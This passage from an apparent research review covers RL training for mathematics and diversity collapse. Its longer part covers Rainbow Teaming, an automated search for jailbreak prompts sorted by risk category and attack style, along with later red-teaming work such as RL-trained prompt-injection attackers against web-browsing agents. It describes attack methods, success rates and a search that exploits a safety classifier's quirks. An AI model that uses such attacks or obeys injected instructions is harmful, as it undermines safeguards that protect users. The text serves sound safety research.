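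Some of the loss of diversity came from the removal of wrong answers. On the coding test HumanEval, less than 10% of the fall remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the stories had become much more alike.

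### Reinforcement learning for mathematics

Havrilla and colleagues used a simpler reward than RLHF does, usually 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Hambro is the seventh of nine authors, and the paper's main text does not describe individual contributions.

The team trained Llama 2 models with 7B and 13B parameters on school mathematics problems and compared PPO, expert iteration and return-conditioned RL. Expert iteration samples 96 solutions to each problem, discards wrong ones and duplicates, fine-tunes the original model on the rest, and repeats. Return-conditioned RL labels each step of a solution as good or bad, trains the model to write steps that match the labels, and then prompts it for good steps.

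The 7B model's results on the GSM8K benchmark include the accuracy of a single answer and pass@96, the share of problems for which at least one of 96 answers was correct.

| Training | Single answer | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes through the data | 36% | 76% |
| SFT, four passes | 41% | 72% |
| PPO after two passes of SFT | 43% | 80% |
| PPO after four passes of SFT | 44% | 77% |
| Return-conditioned RL | 45% | 73% |
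| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% |

Expert iteration, the simplest method, did best. When the models started without SFT, it also led on SVAMP, a second set of problems, but PPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K, raising the 13B model's accuracy from 3% to 41%. Rewarding intermediate steps or adding a reward model improved final accuracy little, if at all.

Pass@96 can be high even when a model is unreliable. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 96 attempts is about 86%. RL can make such rare successes dependable by reinforcing them.

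That is mostly what Havrilla and colleagues found. Extra SFT improved single answers but lowered pass@96, while PPO improved both. Yet the highest pass@96 that any 7B model reached after RL was 81%, using expert iteration with a reward model, compared with 76% after light SFT. The RL models also soon stopped improving, and different algorithms and rewards led to similar results. The team concluded that the models explored little beyond solutions they could already produce.

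Havrilla and colleagues found that long SFT reduced the number of different correct solutions, and that RL helped to avoid this because the model kept generating new training examples. This appears to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' results on diversity, but Havrilla and colleagues' full SFT run went through the data four times, while Kirk and colleagues' summarisation model saw each example once. Havrilla and colleagues also measured the variety of correct solutions only, not of all answers.

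### Does RL add new reasoning ability?

This question was debated more widely in 2025. Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models could overtake their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts, and argued that RL does not extend reasoning beyond the base model. Havrilla and colleagues' findings also suggest this, though they saw pass@96 rise slightly rather than fall. Olmo 3's results on GSM8K fit the pattern too. All its versions solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, but the base model's single answers were right 56% of the time, compared with 93% for Think. However, GSM8K is too easy for such models to show much about whether they gained new abilities.

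Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explained the decline differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. In RL training, the model often attempts each problem only eight times per round. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem cannot noticeably improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike. In their experiment with a 7B mathematics model, training from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised single-answer accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

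Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RL, though the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these gains could be luck, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row almost half the time. Their other experiment is stronger evidence, because training only on problems with no successes among the eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The limit that Havrilla and colleagues observed may therefore be due in large part to how they and others applied RL. Havrilla's experiments used small Llama 2 models and school-level problems, so they could not have settled the question.

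## Rainbow Teaming: searching for many different prompts that make a model fail

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. An input that succeeds is called an adversarial prompt. If it gets the model to do something that its safety training should prevent, people often call it a jailbreak. Testing by hand is slow, and in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write attacks on another. But automated attackers of this kind tended to find the same few weaknesses repeatedly.

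Samvelyan and colleagues designed Rainbow Teaming to find many different weaknesses in one search. A program that optimizes only for attack success tends to settle on whatever works best, much as RLHF can narrow a model's answers. Other methods, such as PAIR, have an attacking model rewrite a prompt until the target complies, but a person must first specify each harmful request. A narrow set of attacks misses other faults and makes poor training data for a safer model.

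Hambro is the fourth of the paper's twelve authors. The paper lists the first three (Samvelyan, Sharath Raparthy and Andrei Lupu) as equal contributors and doesn't describe Hambro's contribution. In the thesis, Samvelyan claims to have had the original idea and co-led the work. According to The Org, Hambro had already moved to Anthropic when the paper appeared.

### Quality-diversity search

A quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. It uses a fitness function f(x), which measures how good a solution x is, and a descriptor d(x), which records what kind of solution it is. For every kind z, the search tries to find the x with d(x) = z that has the highest f(x). An ordinary optimiser returns only the x with the highest fitness overall.

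MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, does this with a grid called an archive. Each cell holds the best solution found so far for one combination of features. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, alters it, measures the fitness and features of the result, and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a solution with lower fitness, the algorithm stores the new one there. Since solutions compete only within their own cell, a mediocre solution of a rare kind can stay in the archive, and a later alteration may turn it into a good solution of another kind.

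Rainbow Teaming grew out of research on games. In the earlier MADRID project, Samvelyan and others used quality-diversity search to find situations where a strong football-playing agent made mistakes. Their archive divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. Rainbow Teaming's archive is divided by kind of prompt instead.

### One step of the search

The paper's trivia experiment, a harmless example, searched for factual questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly. The archive's three features were topic (ten options), question word (who, what, when or where) and length (ten ranges). One question it found was "What was the name of the ship in the novel 'Moby-Dick'?" The 7B model answered "USS Enterprise", while the larger Llama 2-chat 70B correctly answered "Pequod".

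Suppose that this question is already in the archive. One step of the search could then go like this, with an invented rewrite:

1. The algorithm picks the *Moby-Dick* question at random from the archive.
2. It chooses a different cell to fill, such as short "where" questions about travel. Cells with low fitness are more likely choices.
3. A language model called the mutator rewrites the question once for each feature. The result might be "Where did the Pequod set sail from?"
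4. The algorithm compares the wording of the two questions and discards the new one if they are too similar.
5. The 7B model answers the new question, and so does the 70B model.
6. A judge model decides whether the question is factual and whether the 70B model's answer is better. If so, the question enters the cell with a fitness of 1. If not, it enters only if the cell is empty, with a fitness of 0.1, so that later steps have something to build on.

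Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before generating a prompt, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites generates a solution and then assigns it to a cell. Choosing the cell first avoids the errors of an automatic classifier and prevents the mutator from neglecting whole categories.

After 1,000 steps, 97% of the cells held a question, and the average fitness was 0.91. Building on earlier questions helped, since a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% of the cells, with an average fitness of 0.79 and less varied questions. But the judge had no reference answers, so a fitness of 1 means only that it preferred the larger model's answer. One of the paper's successful examples asks where a vaguely described equation about gravity originated, and the judge accepted "Cambridge" as the answer.

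### Results on unsafe answers

For the main experiments, the team built an archive of 10 by 10 cells, with categories of risk, such as fraud and self-harm, along one side and styles of attack, such as role play and misspelling, along the other. Llama 2 70B was both mutator and judge. The judge compared the target's answers to the new prompt and to the prompt already in the cell, and the archive kept the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

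The attack success rate is the share of the archive's 100 prompts that drew an unsafe answer. The team ran the search three times on each model, for 2,000 steps per run, and had GPT-4 classify the answers. The rate was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. It was at least 90% for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat, so the larger versions were not noticeably safer.

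These rates are for the best prompts from a long search, and an ordinary harmful request would succeed far less often. Each step used two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, usually for a batch of 16 prompts. A full run needed up to about 224,000 answers to fill 100 cells, and typically took two days on a cluster where the team had access to 128 to 256 Nvidia A100 chips. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computing power but consider it competitive with paying people to write prompts.

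The results also depend on what counts as a success. In a separate test, the team wrote ten prompts for each of 100 specific harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark and allowed four attempts per prompt. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 of the behaviours according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but on only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR did worse with the same mutator, succeeding on 11 and one respectively. Rainbow Teaming seems to be much better at showing that a model is weak in some category than at obtaining a particular piece of harmful content.

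Prompts found on one model were about half as successful on others, but this depended heavily on which model they were found on and which they were tried on. Those found on Llama 3 worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o 66% of the time, while those found on Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A developer who searches for prompts on an easily fooled model will therefore learn little about a safer one.

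When the team added an old Meta instruction that stressed safety, the attacks' success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B fell from 92% to 51%. Meta had already dropped this instruction because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

### Keeping the prompts different

The grid alone doesn't guarantee variety, because one effective prompt may fit several cells with small changes. The algorithm therefore discards a rewritten prompt if it shares too many words and word sequences with its parent. In the safety experiments, it discarded about 24% of the rewrites.

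Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their average overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. The unfiltered archive was also more repetitive, so a standard compression program could shrink it to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third for the filtered one.

The categories also limit variety. The team fixed them in advance, so even a full archive, with faults in every listed category, cannot reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to list. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that a future version could discover its own categories.

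### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The team had the judge compare answers instead of scoring each one, because earlier research had found that language models' judgments match people's more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, so once a prompt reaches it, the algorithm cannot identify a better one.

To test this choice, they replaced the judge with Llama Guard's estimated probability that an answer was unsafe. The resulting prompts scored higher when Llama Guard evaluated them but lower when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search had exploited quirks of Llama Guard. A policy can exploit a reward model in the same way during RLHF. Many scores also soon reached the maximum of 1, after which the archive hardly changed, whereas it kept improving with the judge that compared answers.

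Comparison reduces this problem, but the method still relies on AI judges both to guide the search and to measure the results. Four authors checked 100 answers by hand. They agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81%, and with Llama Guard 78%. This agreement is reassuring about the averages, although the annotators were not independent of the project.

The automatic judge was less reliable on cybersecurity. The team searched for prompts that would make four models produce insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and the judge classified every prompt in the final archives as a success. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for the two 7B models, and 80% for the 34B and 70B models. The attacks were still highly effective, but the judge's results did not show this difference between the smaller and larger models.

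### Training a model on the prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues then tested whether the prompts could make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times on Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote safe refusals to the prompts from 12 of these runs, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on those refusals. They kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before | After |
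|---|---|---|
| Attack success, held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, new search | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The 0.3% on the held-out prompts is one success in 300. The model lost less than one percentage point on each general test, and its helpfulness rating from a reward model fell only from 0.518 to 0.513. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench, as measured by Llama Guard, fell from 14% to zero, so the model also became more resistant to at least one other method of attack.

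The 39% is a better measure of robustness. The search had developed both the held-out prompts and the training prompts against the old model, so the held-out prompts test whether the model learned to refuse attacks very similar to those it had seen. The new search could look for whatever weaknesses remained, as a real attacker would. But it used the same categories and mutator as before, so an attacker with different techniques might have succeeded more often.

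A model can become safer by refusing everything that looks suspicious, but this makes it less useful. The general tests, which use mathematics problems and exam questions, would also fail to reveal this.

### Llama 3 and later versions of the method

Meta used Rainbow Teaming as one of several techniques for generating extra adversarial examples for Llama 3's safety training, according to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). But most of the safety data came from people, and the report doesn't separate the method's contribution from the rest. Meta also trained the models on harmless prompts that resemble adversarial ones, to discourage needless refusals. Its human testers found that conversations with several turns generally led to more harmful answers, whereas Rainbow Teaming searches only for single prompts.

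*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) modified Rainbow Teaming by letting each cell hold many prompts and replacing the comparisons with scores. In one experiment, it produced 10,418 different prompts, while the original method produced 100. Across four models, its success rates were 40% to 89%, compared with 3% to 64% for the researchers' version of Rainbow Teaming.

That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Dang and colleagues used a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of the original 70 billion, which may explain why Rainbow Teaming did much worse than in its own paper. They also guided their search with a small version of Llama Guard 3 and measured success with a larger version. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that guiding the search with Llama Guard's scores inflates the success rate measured by Llama Guard. In a separate test, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of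 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, compared with 20.5% for a rival method.

People still choose the categories in RainbowPlus. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) removes the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) keeps an archive but searches over attack strategies instead of exact wording, which makes the results easier for developers to interpret.

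*T-MAP* (2026) applies the archive to agents that use tools, whose actions can be dangerous as well as their text. It also measures the variety of actions, wording and meaning separately, because the attacks in a full archive may still be similar. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a MAP-Elites search on four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that safety did not improve steadily from one to the next.

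Other researchers train the attacking model itself. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) combines this training with quality-diversity search. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses RL, and another model proposes many different goals for the attacker.

RL alone can bring back the original problem, a lack of diverse attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker only to succeed, while a second model learned to resist it. In three runs, the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, but the diversity of its attacks fell to 61% to 63% of its original level. In two of the runs, diversity rose at first, so a short experiment could have missed the decline. The test covered only 26 harmful behaviours and one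 pair of models.

### Automated red teaming of current models

Frontier developers now routinely use automated red teaming. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an attacker trained by RL to find weaknesses to prompt injection in a web-browsing agent, so that OpenAI can fix them.

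OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI used RL to train GPT-Red, an attacking model, against a group of defending models that learned at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks. In scenarios new to it, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

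OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Samvelyan and colleagues had expected repeated rounds of attack and training to make a model more robust, but they tested only one round. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, with no loss of general ability. Like the 0.3% figure for Llama 2, this one measures failures on attacks from the same source as the training data. An attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

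According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked and searched for new attacks with its latest automated attackers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also has a section on robustness against adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to the model.

Outside tests show that such attacks still succeed on some requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attacks to try to get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges called the answer harmful. The two methods used on all three models had a combined success rate of 5.8% on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on the newer Fable 5.1.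 Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1, so the higher rate doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5.

These rates are not comparable with Rainbow Teaming's 92%, because Franco counted every request attempted, while Samvelyan and colleagues counted only the best prompt in each cell. Judging also remains difficult. Of the same 6,840 apparent successes, the strictest of the five judges classified 20% as harmful and the most lenient classified 66.5% as harmful.
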